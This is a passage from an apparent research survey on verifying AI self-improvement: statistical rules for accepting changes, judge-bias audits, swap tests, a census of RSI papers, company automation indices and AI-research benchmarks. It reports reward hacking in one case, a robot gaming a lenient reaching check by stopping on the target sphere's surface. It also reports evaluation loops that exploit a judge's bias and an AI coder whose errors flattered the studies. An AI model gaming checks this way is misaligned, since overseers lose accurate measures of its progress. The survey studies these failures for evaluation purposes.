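For each comparison, it looks only at the tasks that one system passes and the other fails. A candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half of these on average. REUSE calculates how likely the candidate's wins would be if each disputed task were a coin toss, and promotes the candidate only if that probability is below the comparison's share of the error limit. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, the share is

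δ = α · wₜ · vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the overall limit, C(t − 1, p) counts the ways in which the p promotions could have been spread over the earlier rounds, wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)].

With an overall limit of 5% and eight candidates per round, each comparison in the first round gets about 0.16%. By round 100, after three promotions, each comparison's share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A candidate would then have to win more than 50 disputed tasks without losing any, or win by a larger margin if it lost some.

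The improvement needed grows much more slowly than the share shrinks. If the two systems disagree on a tenth of 2,000 test tasks, a true gain must be about 2.7 points for REUSE to detect it reliably in the first round, and about 6 points in round 100. With 10,000 tasks, the figures are about 1.2 and 2.7 points. A long search therefore needs a large test set to avoid rejecting small but real improvements.

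REUSE guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that all promoted changes are true improvements. The guarantee requires the test tasks to be a random sample of the tasks that matter, independent of everything that shaped the search. A public benchmark that the proposer's model had seen in training would not qualify.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that classifies forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers measured the true effect of each promotion on a separate set of 50,000 examples. They ran every method 30 times with 2,000 test examples. The usual rule, which promotes the best-scoring candidate, made 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of all its promotions. For the worst method, 20.7% of promotions were false. REUSE made no false promotions with either 2,000 or 10,000 test examples.

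However, the usual rule's final system was just as good, with a true gain of 7.04 points against 7.02 for REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting damage in this experiment. The main benefit of REUSE was a record in which every promotion was real. A simpler correction that divided the error limit equally also avoided false promotions, but it was so strict with 2,000 examples that the system gained only 2.35 points. The experiment used classification with a standard software library, which is far from self-modifying agents. Sun and colleagues leave those agents for later work.

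Accepting false improvements can do more harm in agent loops. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested rules for accepting changes to an agent's harness on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark. When the rule accepted any change that raised the score, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior, and performance fell by up to 5 points from its peak during a run.

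TRUST limits the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm, whereas REUSE is designed to prevent any false promotions. TRUST starts with an error budget and allows more risk on the next test as the number of accepted updates grows. A language model reads the history and sets how much of the remaining budget to use on each candidate. A poor decision can waste some of the budget but cannot exceed it. TRUST cut the share of inferior updates to 2.78% and ended with higher scores than the other statistical rules.

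TRUST lets the proposer learn from earlier test results, which REUSE forbids. TRUST therefore also has to assume a limit on how much this reuse can inflate a candidate's score. If the true inflation exceeds that limit, the guarantee fails.

### When the auditor shares the judge's mistakes

New tasks do not help if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the development judge. For example, if the judge overrates confident-sounding answers, a loop that trains on its scores will produce more of them, and an auditor with the same weakness will report the change as progress.

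Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe this with a number λ, the extent to which the auditor shares the judge's bias. It is 0 if the auditor's errors have nothing to do with that bias and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. Provided that the auditor's other errors average zero,

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected rise in the judge's bias.

If training makes the judge overrate the system by an extra 5 points and λ is 0.6, the audit will overstate the gain by 3 points. More test tasks will not remove this error, because it does not come from chance.

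Using another company's model as the auditor does not guarantee a low λ, as the self-play experiment described earlier showed. Estimating λ requires comparing the auditor with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the auditor's, such as running the code or asking experts whose rate of agreement has been measured.

MASS is a system in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Model judges scored its later versions higher, though one of the two outside judges had also generated the synthetic tasks. But on two benchmarks that check answers by running them, the system's scores fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

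Physical or executable checks can also be flawed. One robotics project accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task it was meant to learn. The evaluator for reaching movements counted any position within a sphere around the target as a success, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. An audit has to measure the outcome people want, which these intermediate checks did not.

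Testing whether the process has improved is especially hard in research whose answers can't be checked by running them. If models judge both the research and the improvement in research ability, part of any measured gain may be in the ability to persuade those models.

### Why one run cannot isolate the improver

In a typical self-improvement run, the system and its improver change together, so a later improver works on a later system. Even with perfectly accurate scores, a larger gain in a later round could therefore come from a better improver or from a system that happened to be easier to improve.

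Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8, so the choice of improver makes no difference. A run shows the earlier improver working on A and the later improver on B.

| | Gain from system A | Gain from system B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

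The missing cells show that the later improver is no better than the earlier one, although the two observed results make it appear better by 0.7. Matching the systems by score would not have prevented this error, since A and B have the same score. Comparing observed gains can also miss a real improvement, because a system's gains shrink as it approaches the maximum score, even if the improver is getting better.

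They call this the diagonal problem, because the run fills in only the diagonal of the table. They prove that if the system's state fully determines which improver works on it, no number of such runs can separate the two effects. The proof treats the improver as a part that someone could in principle combine with any system. Randomness can help, because it may pair the same system with two different improvers. But loops in which the improver changes only through the system's own edits come close to the worst case.

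A swap test provides a missing comparison by giving a saved earlier improver and a saved later one identical copies of the same starting system. Both get the same budget of computing power and data. An audit then compares the resulting systems. The experimenters also have to state whether they want to estimate the difference for this one starting system or the average difference over several.

A swap test requires strictly identical conditions, which rules out several studies. Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, transferred its improver to new tasks together with the agent that does the tasks. SwarmRSI carried parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks. The study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng is not a swap test either, because the later improver may have had a better system to work with.

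*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes two versions of the test. In one, both improvers learn from the same recorded data, so the comparison shows which makes better use of it. In the other, each collects its own data within equal limits, which also tests how well each chooses what to try. The paper recommends repeating the comparison with several starting systems and reporting each improver's absolute gain as well as the difference between the two. If the earlier improver makes a system 3 points worse and the later one makes it 1 point worse, the later improver does better on the swap test even though it harms the system.

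Many studies run a comparison that takes fewer resources than a swap test. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, they let the improver change in one run and hold it fixed in another. This can show that letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run, but it cannot replace a swap test because the two runs soon produce different systems.

### Swap tests so far

Srikanth and colleagues put AIDE² through a swap test they call an "ignition test". They reasoned that self-improvement can accelerate only if the agents it discovers are better at driving the loop than the agent that discovered them. They compared Weco's human-engineered agent, which was the outer agent in the original run, with AIDE₄₇, the best agent the run found in its first 50 steps.

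AIDE₄₇ and the human-engineered agent each served as the outer agent for three runs of 50 steps, with AIDE₄₇ as the initial system to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-engineered agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent, so it may improve systems faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

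The test found no obvious sign that the discovered agent was a worse improver than the one people had built, but three runs per agent are too few for a firm answer. The inner agents' searches vary from run to run, and the grading of their solutions adds more noise. If the loop accepts a bad rewrite by mistake, every later step builds on it. The original run had also ended at 0.778, so the benchmark may have had little room left to show a difference. A firmer answer would need more runs and an audit of each final agent on outside benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

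MetaRSI has the clearest positive result. It can change its data, harness and model, and can also update the procedures that make those changes. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), it cannot edit the tasks and rules used to evaluate it. In the swap test reported by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the original improver and an updated one worked on two copies of the same released system, with equal budgets and sealed data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is direct evidence of a better improver, at least for that starting system. It does not show that the advantage would hold for other systems or that another update would increase it.

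Two more swap tests favoured the later improver. For Sivia, a system that learns to draw, the test compared the first procedure for updating a skill with one the system had learned. For MASS, it compared two generations of the model as optimisers. STOP's mixed results with different models, described earlier, also came from a swap test.

These tests show that improvers can get better in some settings, but not yet how often this happens or how long it continues.

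### How often studies run the right test

For their census, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, for titles and abstracts that mentioned recursive self-improvement (RSI) or a close variant. They found 173 records. Of these, 114 described a working loop, reported an experiment on the result and claimed an improvement. Ninety called their own loop or system RSI, and the main results concern this group.

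Of the 90 studies, 90% tested the final product beyond the development tasks in some way, but some of these reused the test tasks for some choices or did not explain how they kept the test and development tasks separate. Only 60% tested it on tasks that had not been used for any selection. Fewer studies examined the improvement process itself. Twenty-two per cent audited two or more runs of the full loop, and 37% compared the loop with a baseline that had an equal budget.

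The largest gap in the evidence concerned the claim specific to recursive improvement, that the improver itself had become better. Twenty-six studies made this claim. Of these, 23 reported a related comparison, and 22 of the comparisons favoured the proposed method. Only 4 of the 26 compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with matched budgets. Another 3 used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets matched, 7 compared a changing improver with a fixed one, 9 made some other comparison, and 3 made none.

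Cost is part of the reason so few claims about improvers have the right evidence, since rerunning a whole loop can mean training many models. But it is not the main reason, because most of these studies paid to compare improvers and ran a comparison that addressed a different question.

Some of the percentages are less reliable than they look, because an AI assistant did most of the coding. It read each paper, proposed the answers and cited the supporting passages. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers came from whom, and sided with the person in 174 of them. Overall, the AI's first answers matched the final ones in 81% of cases.

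The errors made the studies' product evidence look better than it was. In the checked sample, 45% of the RSI studies tested on tasks unused for selection, compared with 60% in the full census, and 14% audited reruns, compared with 22%. The checked sample is small, so these figures are also uncertain, but they suggest that the census percentages are too high.

The figure of 4 out of 26 is more reliable. A separate coder, who had not seen the first answers, assessed every study that claimed a better improver. The two codings matched on the type of comparison for 81% of the papers they covered, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng then applied their definition of a common start more strictly than either coding had. With only 26 studies, the uncertainty range is still wide, at 6% to 34%.

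The search missed research that avoids the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so 20 well-known studies, most of them from outside the search, were also coded. Eight of these claimed a better improver, and only STOP included a matched swap test. The census covers only what papers report, so it also leaves out any tests that companies have run privately.

### What the evidence tiers can support

Chen, Zhu and Zheng summarise each study's evidence in five tiers.

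| Tier | What the study reports | Studies (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A demonstration, without numbers for the effect of the change | 2 |
| E1 | A gain measured only on the development tasks | 7 |
| E2 | A test of the product on tasks that are at least partly held out | 36 |
| E3 | E2, plus audits across rounds or audited reruns | 32 |
| E4 | E3, plus an improver-related comparison at a matched budget | 13 |

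These tiers summarize how thoroughly a study tested its loop, but they are a poor guide to whether the improver got better. E4 accepts any matched comparison that concerns the improver, including one with a fixed improver or a fixed evaluator. Only four of the 13 E4 studies ran a swap test. A study's tier also depends on which experiments it ran, not on what they found, so STOP is in E4 despite its mixed result. A study can even reach E4 by testing its product on one benchmark and its improver on another.

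The tiers can also understate the evidence about an improver. AIDE² is in E2 because it lacks the audits that E3 requires, although it ran a matched swap test that most E4 studies did not. Readers who want to know about the improver should therefore look for a swap test rather than rely on the tier.

Even an E4 study with a clear swap test would not establish compounding, because one test compares two improvers and yields only one difference. To show that the differences are growing, researchers would need at least three generations of improver and two comparisons, with enough runs to tell a real increase from noise. They would also have to report the total resources used, because a larger gain that took ten times as much computing power may not mean the process is speeding up.

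*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar test based on the work involved. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The paper reserves the term recursive improvement for such gains over several generations. Reductions in work cannot continue for long. If an improvement takes 10 steps at first and each generation saves at least one, the work can be reduced at most nine times. After that, successors have to make larger improvements or handle larger problems.

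Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not measure how many studies test for compounding. Such a test would require considerable resources, given that AIDE²'s single comparison took six runs of 50 steps and still could not distinguish the two improvers.

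## Scales for how much of an organisation's research AI does

A swap test needs an improver that researchers can save, copy and run again. At an AI company, the improver is the whole research organisation, including its staff, models, tools and computing power, and nobody can copy that. Attempts to grade companies have therefore focused on how much of the research AI does and how closely people direct it, which are easier to observe.

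*Four views of AI automation*, an essay about the position in 2025, argues that the company is the right unit to measure. A model's skill at research is a poor guide to how good the next model will be, because many other things affect that. A researcher who works faster improves the company's models in general, but gets little of the benefit back. A company, though, knows where its bottlenecks are and can move resources to them. It can also record what its researchers do and train models to do the same. The essay could point to no public studies at the company level. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026, drawing on a framework from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

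### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks. The first task in the entry closest to an AI researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Nearly everything an AI researcher does fits that description, so it can't show which parts of the job AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a much more detailed list of tasks for AI companies alone.

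The list has six categories that follow the research cycle. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes them as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Each category is divided into subcategories, which together contain more than sixty tasks. The fourth category, "Run", covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping public-facing models stable.

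Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It also gave more detail on tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people seem to disagree about those. This is sensible for a list, but it affects any percentage calculated from it, because a job split into four tasks counts four times as much in a simple tally as one left whole.

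Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The table gives the six ratings, with hypothetical examples from one task, monitoring a training run.

| Rating | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts and fixes faults alone |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how the work gets done | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
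| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the overnight logs, and the engineer finds the fault |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | The engineer tells an agent to test two suspected causes, then chooses a fix |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, an agent finds the fault, tests a fix and asks permission to restart |
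| AL5, autonomous | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent finds the fault, fixes it and restarts the run while nobody is on duty |

AL3 and AL4 differ mostly in who makes the decisions along the way. AL4 covers a wide range, from an engineer who carefully checks the agent's reasoning before approving the restart to one who approves it without reading the reasoning. The second engineer is in the loop only formally, as in the awkward case that Conitzer's working group encountered.

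Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes that others will find better methods, such as internal benchmarks. It also warns that some tasks may become unnecessary before AI learns to do them. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might communicate with one another in other ways, so a company could automate its research while memo-writing stayed at AL0. More seriously, future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list based on human workflows wouldn't cover them. Nobody yet knows which of the sixty-odd tasks AI has to take over before progress speeds up sharply.

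The ratings also leave out the size of the task. Anthropic's June essay describes how its employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. New staff fix a button they have been told is broken. More experienced staff work out for themselves how to reach a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. AI could lead tasks of any of these sizes, and a company where it leads a thousand button repairs is in a different position from one where it leads the quarterly plan.

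### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 together with figures on oversight and computing power, describes how the company makes its models, whereas most published evaluations test what a finished model can do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined records of its own work, including internal documents and Slack messages. It used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale, and calls the result a prototype.

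In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Subtracting the work Claude led leaves about two-thirds or slightly more at exactly AL3, where Claude did large parts of a task while a person directed it closely. This was the most common arrangement at Anthropic, although the headline figure was the 26% that Claude led.

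The zero at AL5 depends partly on a strict reading of that level. According to Mint, Anthropic describes an AL5 system as one that would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. Epoch AI's definition requires only that AI do the task end to end with little or no human involvement, so a person could still choose the task. An agent that ran a routine evaluation every night by itself might therefore reach AL5 under Epoch AI's definition but not under Anthropic's, and two companies with identical practices could report different numbers for full autonomy.

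### The same ratings, different headlines

The share of tasks rated at or above a chosen level is only one way to summarise a set of ratings, and the choice of summary can change which laboratory looks more automated. Suppose laboratories A and B each have ten tasks of equal size. AI leads three tasks and collaborates on seven at A, while at B it leads five and is of marginal use on the other five. B has the larger share of tasks led by AI, but A has the larger share on which AI at least collaborates.

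| | Ratings | Average | Share at AL4 or higher | Share at AL3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | Three 4s, seven 3s | 3.3 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory B | Five 4s, five 1s | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |

B is ahead on the share at AL4, and A is ahead on the other two measures. An average gives every step equal weight, so a rise from 0 to 1, when people start using a chatbot for lookups, counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5, when humans stop supervising the work. A share above AL4 avoids that assumption but ignores all changes at lower levels.

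Anthropic's published shares are enough to estimate its average. If 26% of the work is at AL4, none is at AL5 and at least 90% is at AL3 or higher, the average is between 2.96 and 3.26. If the only change since February was that a quarter of the work moved from AL3 to AL4, that one change would have raised the average by 0.25 points and increased the share at AL4 at least 26-fold.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. If laboratory B's five AL4 tasks take an hour each and its other tasks take nine hours each, AI leads half the tasks but only a tenth of the hours. If a company weights tasks by the hours people spend on them, a job that AI cuts from ten hours to one loses most of its weight just as AI takes it over. Weighting by the time a person would need without AI avoids this, but someone has to estimate that time. A company could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing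 its weights and the share of work at each of the six ratings in each category.

### What else could raise the index

AI rated the tasks as well as doing much of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Incomplete records may be as much of a problem as the use of an AI rater. A researcher might spend an afternoon discussing an approach with a colleague, then give an agent a one-line request and approve the result. Someone reading only the request and the approval would probably rate the task AL4, because the important decisions weren't recorded. Records can also understate AI's role if people write up an agent's work as their own.

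A constant bias of this kind could make the 26% figure too high or too low, but it is unlikely to produce a rise from under 1% in six months. Bias could explain the rise only if the judge had become more lenient or staff had changed what they write down, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact figure.

People could test the judge by rating a random sample of the same work, preferably after talking to the researchers who did it. Human checking matters because the AI assistant that coded most of the RSI census in the previous section made errors in the studies' favour, and only the human check revealed them. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the index, lists two requirements for outside verification: a common method, and validation of the judge by a third party or another company's model. A third party seems safer, because models from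 different companies can make the same mistakes.

The mix of work can also change. Anthropic has reported that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have been done, such as building exploratory tools and making long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. This work is useful, but Claude did not take it over from people, because nobody was doing it.

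New work of this kind can raise the index a lot. For example, a laboratory might have 100 tasks, of which AI leads one. If it adds 34 repair jobs, all led by AI, and the original tasks are done as before, AI's share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134 tasks). There is no evidence that this explains Anthropic's rise, but the headline figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

Economists deal with a similar problem in consumer prices by pricing the same basket of goods each year. A company could likewise rate the same list of tasks every few months and report the result next to the figure for all current work. It could use Epoch AI's list, though that would slowly go out of date. The bias may also reverse in later years. As agents take over the easier tasks, the hard ones will fill more of researchers' time, so an index weighted by hours might stall while automation continued.

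Everything above rests on one company's records. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR has already had wide access for a related study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

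One of METR's public findings supports the index, but only weakly, because the information also came from Anthropic. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR writes that people at Anthropic attributed the speed-up mainly to AI assistance and not to fully autonomous work. That fits an organisation with most of its work at AL3 and none at AL5. The finding still adds some support because interviews and a model reading Slack messages are different methods.

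Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The mid-2027 projection extends a share that Anthropic has measured, though only over a few months of rapid change. Near-full automation would require work to move from AL4 to AL5, and the share at AL5 has so far been zero, so there is no trend to extend. People may let an agent lead quickly but take much longer to stop approving what it does.

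### OpenAI's figures and its two goals

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six categories to classify what its coding agents were doing, whereas Anthropic rated research work, including work that people do. Help Net Security reports that agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning. This might be because people do nearly all the planning, or only because planning takes little time compared with running experiments. OpenAI's figures show where agents spend their effort, but they don't yield a percentage comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

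In June 2026 OpenAI's agents put in less effort than its human researchers. By the September report, the research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. These figures show how much the volume of agent work has grown, but as a measure of automation they have the same weakness as lines of code, because a workday that an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a productive one.

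OpenAI also counted interventions. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. These counts are useful evidence because a log can record each intervention, so nobody has to judge whether the agent "led". A falling intervention rate on tasks of fixed difficulty would be good evidence of growing independence, provided people were still paying attention.

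OpenAI has also set two milestones of its own. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes chief executive Sam Altman, who thought it "plausible" in an October 2025 livestream that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported strong progress towards the second goal, an automated researcher, and kept its target date of March 2028. That system is meant to work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort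 to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

The claim about the intern is credible but easy to satisfy. The definition requires that the system can do such tasks but sets no success rate, so a system that succeeded on a third of them would fit as well as one that succeeded on most. The claim is also consistent with frequent interventions, since an intern works under direction. Altman did not define "intern-level" in his 2025 sentence, which gave OpenAI considerable room to decide what would count. The target date for the automated researcher, March 2028, is still more than a year away, and a stated success rate on a fixed set of problems would make it much easier to judge then whether the company had met its goal.

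Neither goal requires AL5. The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, which corresponds to AL3 or AL4. The researcher would tackle broader problems, but a person would still supervise it, so it could remain at AL4. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI could reach both goals without handing over any of those decisions.

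### Milestones set against the best human researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones that compare AI with the best people in the field. A superhuman coder can do all the coding that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all the intellectual work of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.

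Unlike Automation Levels, these milestones grade how good the AI is. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's work while doing some of it worse than a person would, because a slightly worse agent may still be worth using if it is far cheaper. A company could also have a superhuman coder and still rate low on choosing research directions. Its ratings for building code and running experiments would probably be near the top, so a single average would hide the low rating.

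The three milestones differ in how easy they are to check. A company can give its best engineer and an AI the same coding tasks and compare the results, the time and the cost. Comparing an AI with a researcher is harder, because it may take months to find out whether either chose a good problem. The last milestone, "vastly better", also requires a way to measure how much better one researcher is than another, since the best human provides only a baseline.

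The group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI objects that the underlying benchmarks omit much of what researchers do. A benchmark task such as fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. Epoch AI offers its task list partly to show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

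### Who has the ideas

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in October 2026) proposes a taxonomy of the activities through which AI might contribute to its own improvement. The categories don't form a single ladder, so a company can be doing several at once. The researchers find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

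They also name three quantities that AI companies do not systematically report: the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic has started to report the first in its index, which it intends to update regularly, but voluntary figures from one company are not systematic reporting.

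None of the other scales measures where ideas come from. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new training method, and agents write the code, run 500 experiments and analyse the results. Nearly all the work would be at AL4, even though the idea behind the improvement came from a person. The ratings would be low if an agent suggested the method and people did everything else. A company would also find it hard to record where ideas came from, since a researcher who has talked to Claude all day may not know whose idea it was.

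How much this omission matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues in its June essay that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It argues that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. On this view, a company could speed up a great deal even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person would direct far more work.

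The essay also seriously considers the opposing view that the few decisions humans still make matter most. If so, a company could move from 26% to 90% at AL4 and still progress only about as fast as its researchers could find good problems. The ratings can't show whether this view is right, because they record who did the work but not how much each part contributed to the next model.

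## Benchmarks of AI research ability

Automation Levels describe who does the work, so they depend on a company's habits as well as on what its models can do. A benchmark measures ability more directly. Its designers write a fixed set of tasks, give every AI system the same instructions and resources, and score the results. Outsiders can run many benchmarks on any public model without asking a company for its records.

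In most of these tests the agent works alone from start to finish, so a good score is evidence that AI could do that kind of task at AL4 or AL5, but not that any company has handed the task over. The score also rarely shows which of the two levels applies, because that depends on whether a person still needs to check the result. Nearly every benchmark also begins after people have chosen the problem.

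### Engineering and replication

Early benchmarks of AI research mostly tested engineering. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent receives each competition's description and data and submits predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have placed high enough among the original human contestants. The best agent in the 2024 paper, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in about 17% of the competitions.

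METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making code for AI chips run faster. The agent gets a working but poor solution, a scoring program and some computing power, and has to raise the score. METR gave the same problems to 61 human experts. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off.

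In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), an agent reads a machine-learning paper and must write code that reproduces its main results, without seeing the original code. A language model grades the work against a detailed rubric that the paper's authors helped to write. The best agent averaged 21% across 20 papers. On three of the papers, people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1.

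These scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025. RE-Bench's problems are now part of the larger set that METR uses to measure time horizons. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* called that set nearly saturated, meaning the leading models could already do most of it. By November, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

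A saturated benchmark can still identify weak models, but it can't rank the strong ones. Even if no model had come close to full marks, PaperBench would also be limited because each task starts from someone else's idea and a result known to be achievable. A perfect score would show that AI can carry out research, but not that it could have come up with the idea.

### Improving a model on a fixed budget

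Some newer benchmarks give the agent a task from the AI development cycle, such as post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one high-end chip to do this. The base models are small, at one to four billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent gets no starter code, suggested strategy or human help. It finds its own data and picks its own training method. The final score is an average over four base models and seven tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

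ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* reports that the best agent in the original results averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers released. Agents did better with a narrow target. When GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to call outside software functions, the model scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, according to *PostTrainBench*.

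The official versions of the models are an imperfect baseline. Their developers were not limited to ten hours on one chip, but they were building general assistants rather than aiming at these seven tests. An agent that scored above 51.1% would therefore not necessarily be better at post-training than those developers. A fairer comparison would give human engineers the same ten hours.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project (2026) is a smaller exercise of the same kind. An agent edits the training script of a cut-down version of nanochat, a small open-source language model, and trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the new model predicts unseen text better, then tries another. The loop can run all night unsupervised. However, because the scores are noisy, keeping the best of many can produce false gains, as it does in a null loop.

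METR ran into that problem on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave several models a highly optimised version to improve and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

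METR used these runs to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At $3,300, a person and the best agent would each achieve a speed-up of about 1.3%. At $10,000, a person would achieve about 4%, well above any agent's result.

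The human figure is very uncertain, and the test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but described most of them as adjustments to settings. Still, unlike a pass mark, the method can distinguish an agent that makes small improvements cheaply from one that could replace a researcher on a long project, and it includes the cost of experiments.

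### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an AI can do in one go. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

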